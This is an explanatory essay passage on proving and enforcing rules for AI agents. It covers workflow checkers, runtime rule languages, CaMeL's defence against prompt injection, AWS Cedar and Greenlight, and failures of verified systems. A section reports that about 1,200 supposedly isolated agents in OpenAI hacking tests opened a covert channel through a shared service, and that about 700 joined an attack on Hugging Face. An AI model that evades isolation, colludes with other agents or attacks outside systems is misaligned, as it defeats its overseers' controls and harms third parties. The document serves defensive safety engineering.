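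Rules need to be written carefully. One sample rule labelled "deploy approval" requires approval after a deployment instead of before it. As Xavier and colleagues define this type of rule, it is violated only if a second deployment comes before the approval, so a single deployment that nobody approves passes.

Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes each, which they wrote themselves and seeded with known faults. The rates therefore show what the tool can detect, not how common such faults are. Five workflows had structural defects and ten had no human review. Whether a missing review is a fault depends on the task. The check for human review had one false alarm and a precision of 75%, which implies that three of the ten cases were clear faults and six were arguable.

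On an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes, the structural checks took about a tenth of a second. They are fast partly because they follow one path at a time. If two branches run in parallel, the search follows each separately and does not check how their steps could interleave. The graph also leaves out shared data. Agentproof therefore cannot find the booking fault, in which both agents follow permitted paths.

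The guarantee lapses if the graph changes after the check. Some frameworks let a running system add steps or agents, and Xavier and colleagues acknowledge that someone then has to check the new graph. The new check would take only milliseconds. A harder case is an agent that does all its planning in a small loop, where the language model picks a tool, reads the result and picks the next tool. This agent's graph permits the tools in any order, so a static check can only show that the agent could break almost any rule about order.

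Extracting the graph can also introduce errors. In LangGraph programs, Agentproof identifies a human-review node by the word "human" in its name, so it treats a node called "manager_approval" as a language-model call, which can cause a false alarm. A node called "humanize_text" would presumably count as a human review, which could hide the lack of a real one.

### Rules for single actions and for sequences

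When an agent makes its plan during execution, the plan has to be checked then too. AgentSpec, which Wang, Poskitt and Sun presented in 2025, is a language for writing rules for these checks. Each rule names a triggering event, the conditions to test, and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. In their tests, the rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe runs by agents that execute code, and all hazardous actions by simulated household robots.

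These results are for particular rules on particular benchmarks. AgentSpec applies each rule every time its trigger occurs, but it doesn't stop an unsafe action that no rule describes. The rules that OpenAI's o1 wrote for the household robots caught only about 71% of the risky cases.

Some constraints depend on what the agent has already done. For example, a customer-service agent may have to verify a customer's identity before opening the account. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which translates such constraints into logic. While the language model is generating a tool call, a solver checks the call against earlier ones. If the call would break a constraint, Agent-C restricts the model to calls that comply.

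On retail and airline tasks, the share of runs that complied with the constraints rose from about 77% to 100% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from about 84% to 100% with GPT-5. Enforcement should produce full compliance if it works as designed. The share of completed tasks also rose, from about 72% to 75% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from about 66% to 71% with GPT-5. This is more surprising, since one might expect a tool that only forbids actions to reduce the number of tasks completed.

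### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

AgentSpec and Agent-C can stop a bad action only if a rule identifies it. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025) instead prevents untrusted text from adding actions to the plan.

Suppose a user writes, "Pay the invoice that Anna sent me." One language model receives only this request and writes a short program that finds Anna's latest email, extracts the amount and the account number, and makes the payment. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the email and extracts the two values. Ordinary code runs the program and labels every value with its source. Before the payment, it checks a policy, for example that the account number matches the company's list of suppliers.

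The program is complete before either language model reads the email, so no email an attacker could write can add a step to it. An attacker can still put a false account number in the invoice, and only the policy would stop the payment. If the program contains a condition that depends on the email, the email's text also determines which branch runs. The whole argument depends on the correctness of the code that runs the program and tracks the labels.

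On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which some documents contain planted instructions, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without this protection. CaMeL has trouble when a user asks the agent to follow instructions in a document, such as a to-do list in an email. The first language model cannot write those steps into the program because it does not receive the list.

Fides, a later design from Microsoft (2025), allows more flexible plans. The language model still chooses each action after seeing earlier results, but the software hides untrusted text behind variable names. If the language model has to read that text, the software treats its later decisions as untrusted too, and a policy can block them from triggering tools with serious effects.

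### AgentCore Policy and Cedar

In December 2025, Amazon announced Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. Agents' tool calls pass through a gateway, which checks each one individually in milliseconds. According to the AWS security blog, a gateway with a policy attached blocks every call that the policy does not explicitly allow. Companies can describe rules in ordinary language, and the finished rules are written in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for deciding who may do what.

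A Cedar rule applies to one request at a time. Amazon's example rule blocks refunds of more than $1,000, but on its own it permits two $900 refunds to the same customer, because each is within the limit. To limit the total, other code has to keep a running sum, as with the shared payment budget.

According to AWS, enforcement can scale only if the policies are easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour. A solver can check a set of Cedar rules against all possible requests, for example to determine whether any refund above $1,000 could get through. Sometimes a solver finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, and AWS's *Prove it part 2* explains that a sound checker may then report that it cannot determine the result. The company then has to decide whether to deploy the rules without a proof.

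Cedar's developers have also used Lean to prove properties of the language itself, including that a rule forbidding a request always overrides one permitting it. They compare the production Rust code with the Lean version on large numbers of random requests, which is a strong test of the code but not a refinement proof.

The gateway's guarantee covers only tool traffic that goes through the gateway. If an agent also has a general web tool and a password for the refund system, it can issue refunds without any check.

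### AWS Greenlight

AWS previewed a more ambitious service, Greenlight, at its re:Invent conference in December 2026. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes how it works. A language model drafts rules from a company's procedures, security standards and records of past tool calls. Automated reasoning then checks for conflicting rules and for ways an agent could reach resources outside its approved access. Before accepting a proposed rule, staff can see which past calls it would have blocked.

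The approved rules run in the AgentCore gateway or in Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents. Greenlight blocks any tool or network destination the company hasn't allowed, which should leave an agent fewer ways around the checks.

In his keynote, AWS chief executive Matt Garman argued for proof on the grounds that small error rates add up over long jobs. ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* reports his claim that with mathematical logic "there is no chance of misinterpretation" and no way for an agent to break a specified rule. In its announcement, quoted in TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'*, AWS also claimed that Greenlight's accuracy means agents "can be trusted with even high-stakes tasks".

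Shawn Bice, whom InfoCom's *Shawn Bice, VP of AI Services AWS* (2026) identifies as the head of the company's Automated Reasoning Group, was more cautious. According to Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, he said that a proof applies only to the policies and system that the customer has specified and modelled. He called Greenlight one tool among several and said there was no miracle solution for AI safety. The software can reveal that the legal and finance departments want incompatible rules, but people have to settle the conflict. Bice declined to give a general estimate of how much time and money it takes to turn company policies into rules.

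Garman's claim is reasonable for a rule already in mathematical form, as long as every action passes through the check. It cannot cover the earlier step, in which a language model turns company documents into rules, so the reviewers have to catch any errors the model makes in interpreting the documents.

Greenlight also doesn't stop errors from adding up. Many errors, such as choosing a slower flight than the customer asked for, break no rule. If the agent attempts a forbidden action, blocking it prevents the harm but leaves the task unfinished.

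One of Bice's examples shows how hard it can be to turn a goal into an enforceable rule. He suggested that an airline could give its agents a rule, not merely an instruction, never to leave a passenger stranded. A check on tool calls could stop an agent from cancelling a ticket until it has reserved another seat. But if the airline cancels the flight and the agent does nothing, there is no call to block and the passenger is still stranded.

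Greenlight's support for multi-agent systems is planned but not yet available. Delta Air Lines intends to use the service to verify that its agents follow company policies, and the mortgage-software company LoanLogics has similar plans for the rules that lenders must follow.

### The claims side by side

| Tool | What the guarantee covers | Main assumptions | When the check happens |
|---|---|---|---|
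| Agentproof | Every single path through the workflow graph | The graph matches the program and stays the same | Before deployment |
| AgentSpec | Every action that triggers a rule | The rules describe the dangerous actions, and their conditions are accurate | During the run, at each trigger |
| Agent-C | Every sequence of tool calls in a run | The constraints are right, and the record of earlier calls is complete | While the language model generates each call |
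| CaMeL | Every text that untrusted data could contain | The user's request is trustworthy, and the policies and the supporting code are correct | Program fixed before reading the data; policies checked at each tool call |
| AgentCore Policy | Every tool call through the gateway | No other route to the tools exists, and the rules are right | At each call; a solver can analyse the rules beforehand |
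| AWS Greenlight | Every case in the modelled rules and system | The formal model matches the real system, and staff approved the right rules | Before deployment and at each call |

A limit on individual refunds holds in every interleaving, because the order of events does not affect it. None of these tools, as described here, proves a property that depends on how several agents' steps interleave. A company that needs the booking rule or a joint spending limit still has to prove separately that it handles shared data correctly.

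### The verifier tax

Enforcement is of little use if it keeps agents from finishing their work. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, studied this with two small language models on airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, in 2,970 runs. In the simplest arrangement, the agent acted unchecked. In the strictest, the agent's language model also served as a verifier, with the company's policy in its prompt, and judged each action before it took effect. After a rejection, the agent received an explanation and could try again. After three rejections in a row, the system let the last attempt through, but this happened in fewer than 1.5% of the checked runs.

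In the best-known result, the verifier blocked 94.1% of unsafe actions in one setting, GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks. But in most settings, fewer than 5% of tasks ended both correctly and safely. The table compares completion rates with and without the verifier.

| Language model and tasks | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed safely, with verifier | Completed at all, no verifier | Completed at all, with verifier |
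|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 21.5% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.7% | 25.3% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 2.9% | 4.9% | 5.5% |

The verifier did not cause the low rates of safe completion, which were already close to zero without it. It also made little difference to how many tasks the agents completed. Its clearest drawback was that arrangements with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

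Most violations arose because agents relied on details they had made up. Sah and colleagues note that a verifier that only reads text has trouble detecting this. They found the violations afterwards with an auditing script. With GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, 20.9% of runs reached the right result with at least one violation that the verifier had let through. That is hard to reconcile with a 94.1% blocking rate unless the verifier and the audit applied different standards. The paper also describes the figure as a share of unsafe actions in one place and a share of runs in another.

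Sah and colleagues emphasize that agents rarely recover after a rejection, but these agents rarely succeeded anyway. Runs with a rejection and no other error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with no rejection or other error. They acknowledge that much larger language models may behave differently. To catch made-up details, they propose that ordinary code should reject any identifier that did not appear in an earlier tool result, an idea close to CaMeL's source labels.

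Agent-C's results show that enforcement need not reduce task completion. On the same kinds of task, it reached full compliance and completed three to five percentage points more tasks. It used much stronger language models, a solver in place of a language-model verifier, and a method that guides the language model to a permitted call instead of rejecting a finished one. The two studies don't show which of these differences matters most. The verifier tax is therefore best read as a finding about weak agents with an unreliable verifier. Concordat's results support that reading, because strict enforcement of step order left task completion about the same.

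### A survey of 38 studies

Dantas and colleagues call the verifier tax the most consequential empirical finding in their survey, though they acknowledge that it rests on one study. Their summary omits that safe completion was almost as rare without a verifier.

The tools above fit the survey's conclusion that no approach combines soundness, completeness, scale, faithfulness to meaning and usefulness. Agentproof is incomplete because it can reject a correct workflow. CaMeL prevents some tasks from being completed. Cedar rules give exact answers about a request's data, but they cannot determine whether a customer's reason for a refund is genuine.

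A missed study could overturn the claim that no approach does this, and the search behind the claim had gaps. A single reviewer screened 71 records and did not keep the individual decisions. Three members of the survey team, including the original reviewer, repeated the search in September 2026 and agreed well on what to include (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But the new search returned only 13 of the original 38 studies, and it found ten eligible studies that the first search should have found. All three reviewers also voted to exclude three studies that the survey had counted.

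Dantas and colleagues also rated 12 of the 38 included studies at high risk of bias and only 6 at low risk. A better search probably wouldn't change the main conclusion, because the undecidability and complexity results already rule out a method that is sound, complete and fast for every system. A missed study could still describe a tool that has all five qualities for a narrow class of agents, such as those that only issue refunds.

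## How do verified systems still fail?

A system with a sound proof can still crash, lose data or leak secrets if the proof relies on a false assumption. In TraceFix, for example, agents departed from the checked design. A specification can also be vacuous or mistaken. Researchers have identified which assumption failed in several other verified systems. None of these systems uses a language model, but agent systems depend on the same kinds of software: replicated databases, compilers and network protocols.

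### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues searched for bugs in three research prototypes: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers and has machine-checked proofs about its running code. But the proofs don't cover all of the code, and they mostly leave out the interface code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk.

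The team read the code and specifications, looked for assumptions that might be false, and wrote tests for them. They also ran the systems with a tool that duplicated and reordered network messages, interrupted disk writes and returned false error messages. When they found a bug in one system, they checked the other two for it.

They found 16 bugs: 11 in interface code, 2 in specifications and 3 in verification tools. The table shows some of the interface bugs.

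| System | False assumption | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Verdi | One read from the network returns a whole request | Part of a request arrived, and the server crashed |
| Verdi | Replacing a saved copy of the data is a single step | A crash came after the server erased the old copy but before it had saved the new one, and data was lost |
| Verdi | If a file won't open, it does not exist | After a temporary error, the server answered as if earlier operations had never happened |
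| Chapar | The network delivers each message exactly once | A duplicate of an old update overwrote a newer one |
| Verdi | Memory never runs out | A server crashed while helping another that was over 500,000 requests behind |

The last crash occurred in code that Verdi's tools had generated from verified code. The proof covered the result of the calculation but not how much memory the calculation needed.

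Nine of the 11 interface bugs made servers crash or hang. Verdi and Chapar had proofs of safety but not of liveness, so a server that stopped answering did not contradict the proofs.

A bug in IronFleet's build tool could make it report that any program was correct, even one that asserted "false". The tool stopped reading the verifier's output too early and missed the message that the prover had crashed. Another bug, a mismatch between the prover and its libraries, caused such a crash.

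IronFleet's specification did not require each request to take effect exactly once, although the code ensured it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to remove this protection, and the program still passed verification. They counted this omission as a specification bug, but IronFleet's developers knew about it and disagreed, because they understood the guarantee differently. A company that used such a system for payments could pay an invoice twice if it assumed that each request would take effect exactly once.

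The study also contains good evidence for verification. In more than eight months, the team found no bugs in the verified protocols that coordinate the servers, which are hard to get right. They then sampled 555 bug reports, covering one year, from four widely used unverified systems. Twelve reports concerned protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing total bug counts, since the unverified systems have many more features and users.

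They attribute the difference to redundancy. In verified code, a programmer's mistake survives only if a flaw in the specification or the verifier hides it, whereas in interface code a single mistake is enough to cause a bug. The interface parts typically contain only a few hundred lines, so engineers can test them thoroughly. The team's testing tools detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

### A compiler with unproved parts

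CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates code written in the language C into instructions for a processor. Its developers have proved that its main translation steps preserve a program's meaning. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) compared CompCert with ten other compilers by giving them randomly generated programs. Each program had only one correct result, so if two compilers gave different results, at least one was wrong.

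Over three years, the team reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. Six of CompCert's mistranslations came from its front end, which its developers had not yet verified. In one, the program checked whether −1 was less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1. The result should have been true, but in the translated program it was false.

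Two further bugs came from the formal model of the processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction that does not exist. Its developers had assumed that the assembler, the next program in the chain, would reject such instructions. It did, so the missing limit caused a failed build but no wrong results.

The tests mainly targeted the middle of each compiler, which rewrites programs to make them faster. Yang and colleagues found bugs there in every compiler except CompCert, where this part was verified. After they reported bugs in CompCert's front end, its main developer extended the proof to cover more of it. Yang's team then used about six years of processor time to test the development version and found no more mistranslations. This is stronger evidence for the value of proof than the database study, because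 the team ran the same kind of test on all the compilers.

Compiler bugs can also undermine proofs about other software. In 2009, the developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel, published a proof that its C code matches its specification. They said they assumed that the compiler, the hand-written assembly code and the hardware were correct. Yang and colleagues point out that an incorrect compiler could defeat this kind of verification, because the processor runs the compiled program, not the C code. An operator who relies on seL4 to keep agents apart also relies on any of these assumptions that remain unproved.

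### What the WPA2 proofs left out

WPA2 is a security protocol for Wi-Fi. When a phone joins a network, it agrees on a new encryption key with the access point through a handshake. In 2005, researchers published proofs that the key stays secret and that each side can confirm the other's identity. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) describes these as proof sketches. The encryption method had its own proof, which required that a counter never repeat a value under the same key.

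In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could make a Wi-Fi device reinstall a key it was already using. This reset the encryption counter, so the device reused old counter values and the attacker could decrypt its messages. Vanhoef explains in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that the attack does not contradict the proofs about the Wi-Fi handshake, because the key stays secret and the attacker impersonates nobody. The proofs did not model when a device installs the key.

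In the notation of assume-guarantee reasoning, with H for the handshake and E for the encryption, researchers had shown

⟨true⟩ H ⟨the key stays secret⟩ and ⟨no counter value repeats⟩ E ⟨messages stay private⟩.

The guarantee on the left does not imply the assumption on the right. Connecting them would have required a proof that the handshake never resets the counter of a key in use, but the handshake could reset it.

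The standard itself allowed the reset, so proving that a device followed the standard would not have helped. Windows and iOS 10 departed from the standard, which protected them from the main attack but not from a related one.

The first repairs had no formal proof either. Vanhoef and Piessens argued informally for one set of changes, and the standards body IEEE adopted a slightly different one. In 2018, the two researchers found variants of the attack that got around both. Cremers and colleagues then built the first formal model detailed enough to show the attacks. The model includes key installation and a power-saving mode that seems irrelevant to security but gave attackers another way in. It also lets the attacker exploit repeated counter values, whereas such models traditionally treat encryption as unbreakable without the key. The team proved that, with the right repairs, the keys stay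 secret and the handshake confirms identities.

### A channel between isolated agents

In July 2026, OpenAI tested agents on hacking exercises that each agent was supposed to solve alone. OpenAI's technical report describes how each run was meant to be isolated, in a separate environment with controls on network access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate. They used a service that OpenAI had provided for another purpose, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

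The incident is evidence about isolation as an assumption, not about a failed proof. To understand how much can depend on this assumption, let Rᵢ be the set of states that agent i can reach when it works alone. If n agents share nothing, every reachable state of the whole system lies in

R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ.

One can then verify each agent separately and ignore the order in which they act. But if the agents share a channel, each agent's next step can depend on what any other has written. An agent may then reach states outside Rᵢ, and the separate proofs no longer cover the system. A channel shared by all 1,200 agents connects 719,400 pairs.

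An argument that no single agent can carry out some harmful act also fails when agents can work together. METR found that the agents together reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Statistical claims can fail for the same reason. If the agents in 1,200 test runs can exchange messages, the runs are not independent, so the rule of three does not apply.

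Some proofs hold without isolation. The payment agent's invariant, N + U = G, holds whatever the language model writes, even if another agent secretly tells the model what to write. The rule about salary data is easier to break, because ordinary code can enforce the rule only on the channels it monitors.

Even the payment invariant holds only if agents cannot alter the code that enforces it or the stored approvals. In the July incident, agents also exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in supporting software. A proof that assumes such software is correct would not cover what the agents did after exploiting it.

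As with WPA2, closing the known route was not enough. According to OpenAI, agents had already used the same service in May to leave each other notes. In early July, the company blocked the weaknesses it had found and restricted how agents could use the service. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and the next day agents found a new way to communicate through the service. A more cautious formal model would treat every shared service as a record that all agents can read and write, unless proved otherwise.

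### Assumptions to publish with a proof

OpenAI's report warns that it is not enough to "establish security guarantees and invariants once", because systems change quickly and harmless-looking changes can combine to open a gap. Operators can recheck a proof's assumptions after each change only if they have a list of them. For a proof about agents, the list should cover at least the following.

1. Channels. List every way in which one agent can affect what another reads, including shared files, caches, logs and package services. If the proof assumes that two agents cannot communicate, name the mechanism that prevents it. Testers can then try to pass a message between them.

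2. Tools. List what each tool can do, not just what it is for. A new tool that runs arbitrary commands could bypass the payment agent's checks.

3. Timing. State which groups of actions the proof treats as a single step, and whether messages can arrive late, twice or not at all. For a liveness property, also state the fairness assumption. Testers can check the single steps by crashing the system halfway through each one, as Fonseca and colleagues' tool did with disk writes.

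4. Identity. Explain how the system determines which agent or person made a request. Many of OpenAI's agents used the same credential for the shared service. If payment agents did this, the code could not reliably enforce a rule that only one of them may pay suppliers.

5. The language model. State whether the proof allows any output. If it doesn't, give the exact version, prompt and settings it applies to. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual prompt and surrounding software. A probability estimated with one prompt may therefore be far off with another.

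6. The checker. Give the version of each verification tool, any limits on the search, and the parts of the code that the proof leaves out. Before relying on a "verified" result, give the same tools a program with a deliberately false claim and confirm that they reject it. Fonseca and colleagues recommend such checks on the actual machines that build the software, and their versions caught the crash that IronFleet's build tool had missed.

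## Should proof be the goal for AI agents?

A proof about a payment agent depends on assumptions that people can list and check. Some researchers want to go much further and require proof that powerful AI systems will not harm anyone. Critics reply that nobody can write down the assumptions such a proof would need.

### The case for proof

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro argue that only proof can reliably control an AI system more intelligent than people, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. Their main tool is proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s. The supplier of a program also supplies a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. The supplier doesn't have to be trusted, because a false proof fails the check. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend this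 rule to drones, DNA synthesis machines and the processors that run AI.

They propose that AI extract the algorithm that a neural network has learned, rewrite it as ordinary code and prove the code correct. They do not expect proofs about large networks themselves. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy case in which a network had learned to add numbers. A program turned the network into Python code, and a proof in the verification language Dafny showed that the code adds all numbers correctly, including numbers absent from the training data. Unlike addition, writing a truthful and tactful reply to a supplier has no exact specification. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing Python programs, doubts that explicit code will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If he is right, some neural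 networks would remain in use, and people would have to make them safe in other ways.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that nothing short of proof is enough. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, some run must violate it, and a powerful AI system may find that run. But a violation can exist and be practically impossible to find. Suppose a login requires a random 128-bit key. Nobody can prove that an intruder will never get in, because a lucky guess would work. At a trillion guesses per second, however, finding the key would take about 5 × 10¹⁸ years on average, however intelligent the intruder. The important guarantee here is a bound on the probability of a break-in, and Tegmark and Omohundro list proofs of such bounds among the problems they want researchers to solve.

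Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, accept such bounds from the start in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that holds if the world model is right. The paper ranks the options for each part by how much safety they would provide, and the table gives examples.

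| Part | A weak option | An intermediate option | The strongest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | Cause-and-effect models that experts have audited | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
| Specification | The impressions of human judges | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
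| Verifier | Improvised tests | Automated search that would eventually cover every input | A proof short enough for people to read |

The rule that payments never exceed approvals is an intermediate specification checked by the strongest kind of verifier. Proofs about agents allow for a whole set of possible behaviours by the language model and show that the property holds for each one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour the same way.

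Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero (2026) make a similar demand for conversations in *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification*. They propose translating an agent's assertions into logical rules and checking whether these contradict the company's requirements. Suppose an agent asserts that invoices without an order are urgent, and later that urgent invoices qualify for payment. If the company requires that a missing order never qualify an invoice for payment, the two assertions together fail the check, although neither breaks the requirement alone. Nieves and colleagues acknowledge that translating real conversations reliably is still an open problem, so their method cannot yet provide the verification they call for.

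### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson (*Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, 2024) objects that proofs are about symbols, whereas the harms people fear happen in the physical world. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out bugs in the landing software, but the proof did not cover the landing itself, or even a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

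Safety is even harder to prove in biology. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to operate only after receiving a proof of safety. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a whole body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A commenter on Dickson's post calls this a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That narrower guarantee is realistic, because a machine can compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and engineers can prove that it never skips the comparison. The proof does not protect against dangerous sequences that are missing from the list.

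To the general objection that the world is too complex, Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a proof can take the world model's uncertainty into account. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

This bound falls as n grows, just as an agent's small error rates add up over a long job. A useful guarantee therefore needs a very small ε, and someone has to justify that value. If the only justification is observation, the proof requires as much testing as it was meant to replace.

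They also argue that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would itself need an accurate world model, so building one must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker has to predict the outcome of only one plan, while a proof has to cover every plan the system might choose. Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and writing those beliefs down as a world model at least lets others criticize them. Hatfield-Dodds is not persuaded, because someone still has to show that the world model fits reality. He would rather list specific threats and ask why each would or would not cause trouble.

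The same difficulty arises in software when an agent can reach other people's systems. In the discussion of Dickson's post, one commenter imagines a program that sends only normal requests, which happen to trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. Proving that the program never does this would require a formal model of every server it can reach. Omohundro says in the same discussion that he aims to secure the infrastructure itself, which here means proving that the server has no such bug. This is more practical, since the server's owner has its code, but it protects only the servers whose owners have done the proof. Omohundro expects the risk to be greatest in the years before everyone has secured their systems this way.

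Dickson's last objection matters to anyone who rents an agent over the internet. A customer can check the proof that comes with the agent, but has no simple way to confirm that the company's server runs the program the proof covers.

### The argument from undecidability

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, no checker can decide for every program whether it ever makes an unapproved payment. Given a program Q that makes no payments, we can write a new program that runs Q and then makes an unapproved payment. The new program makes that payment exactly when Q halts, so a checker that worked for every program could also decide whether Q halts, which no algorithm can do for every program.

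Omohundro answers that nobody needs to verify every program, because engineers can design systems whose safety is provable. In this example, they can run the new program without the bank password and send its payment requests to code that requires an unused approval. This prevents unapproved payments whether or not Q halts, so the company no longer needs to answer that undecidable question.

Proof-carrying code also avoids the theorem, because an algorithm can always check whether a given text is a valid proof. However, the computer rejects some safe programs because nobody has found a proof for them.

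*On Controllability of AI* (2020) claims that even if someone built a safe system, proving it safe would be impossible. It also reports the intuition that, for extremely complex systems, probably no non-trivial property can be proved. The payment rule is a counterexample to that intuition. It is a non-trivial property of a system that contains a language model, and its proof is equally short however complex the model is. The intuition is more plausible for properties that depend on what the model computes.

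### If proofs become cheap

Proofs have been rare in industry partly because experts had to write them by hand. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to take over this work, and language models suit it because a sound checker rejects any invalid proof they write. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 20 chance of success, a valid proof takes 20 attempts on average, and the failures waste only computing time. A complete checker for the proof language MetaMath takes only about 300 lines of Python, and its running time is proportional to the length of the proof.

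Dividing a proof into lemmas makes the search much shorter. A search for a proof of 40 binary symbols covers at most 2⁴⁰ strings, or about a trillion. If the proof splits into two lemmas of 20 symbols each, the search covers at most 2 × 2²⁰, or about two million.

Tegmark and Omohundro cite programs that proved 56.5% of MetaMath theorems in 2020 and 82.6% in 2022. Those theorems already had formal statements, but a company has to write its own formal specification. A language model that writes both the specification and the proof can succeed by proving something too weak, so Tegmark and Omohundro want people to stay in charge of the specification, with AI assistance. As proofs get easier to produce, specifications will make up more of the remaining work.

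The British research agency ARIA has changed its plans because of progress in AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes an £18 million award for a non-profit organization to develop the machine learning needed for verifiable safety guarantees. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained why it had stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. Based on the last four or five leading AI systems, it expected many of these capabilities to arrive soon "by default", and it thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win. This is a funder's forecast and doesn't measure how much work proofs take.

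The programme, which Dalrymple used to lead, now concentrates on tools and applications, and ARIA expects to begin with cybersecurity and microelectronics. Software and chips have exact designs, so Dickson's objection is weaker there than in biology. The whole programme has £59 million (Innovate UK Business Connect, 2026, *ARIA: Safeguarded AI – Cybersecurity*). A call that opened in May 2026 offered £2.5 to £3.5 million to each team that builds AI-verified defences, and £2 to £3 million to a team that attacks systems with AI tools. The call describes the idea that AI-written proofs are practical as a hypothesis. Attackers are a good test of it because they look for assumptions the proofs left out.

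### Safety cases

*Assurance of Agent Systems* (Winikoff, 2010) uses a small example to show how a convincing proof can mislead. A robot must clear rubbish from a grid. It keeps a map of how much rubbish each square holds, and carries what it collects to a bin. Winikoff defined a number that measures the remaining work. Every action except a move reduces this number, and the robot never moves twice in a row, so the number must reach zero, when the grid should be clean.

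Winikoff then tested the program from random starting positions. In some runs the robot stopped while rubbish remained, and in others it tried forever to pick up rubbish that wasn't there. Testing revealed that the proof depended on two unstated assumptions, that the robot's map matches the grid and that there is a bin. A hundred random tests found two kinds of error, and a thousand found all four that can occur when there is a bin. Testing all 35.8 million starting positions for a small grid, within set limits on the amount of rubbish, found no others. Once Winikoff enforced the two assumptions, the errors disappeared, and the proof extended this result to grids of any size.

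Winikoff also cites an analysis of about 1,100 accidental deaths that involved computer failures up to 1992. Faulty interaction between people and computers caused more than 90% of the deaths, and software bugs caused at most 3%. The figures are old, but they suggest that a company should examine the web page where people approve payments as carefully as the code behind it.

Winikoff concludes that verification alone is too narrow and that the strength of the evidence should match the risk. A safety case is one way to organize such evidence. It divides a claim about the real world into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, and the argument that connects them. One claim may rest on a proof and another on tests, while a monitor checks during operation that the assumptions still hold.

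Dalrymple and colleagues also call for safety cases with numerical guarantees from theory, tests or both. They point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is better evidence for careful calculation than for proof. Dickson says such engineering methods produce estimates, and nobody has proved that a bridge will never fall.

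### Dividing the work in a payment system

Suppose a company receives 200 invoices a day. One agent reads them, a second matches them to orders, two more request payments, and a fifth writes a daily summary. A person approves each payment, and only ordinary code has the bank password. The company wants its money to go only to real suppliers, for goods it has received. No single method can establish that, so the safety case divides the claim into parts.

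| Claim | Evidence | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Every payment has its own approval | Proof | Code can enforce it, and an attacker may try any text |
| The agents together stay within the daily limit | Proof | The total could depend on the order of their requests |
| The reading agent extracts the right amounts | Statistical tests | It depends on the language model, and approvers can correct occasional errors |
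| The summary describes the day accurately | Statistical tests | It depends on the meaning of the text, and a mistake costs little |
| A supplier's new bank account belongs to the supplier | Human review | The answer lies outside the system, and fraudsters lie |
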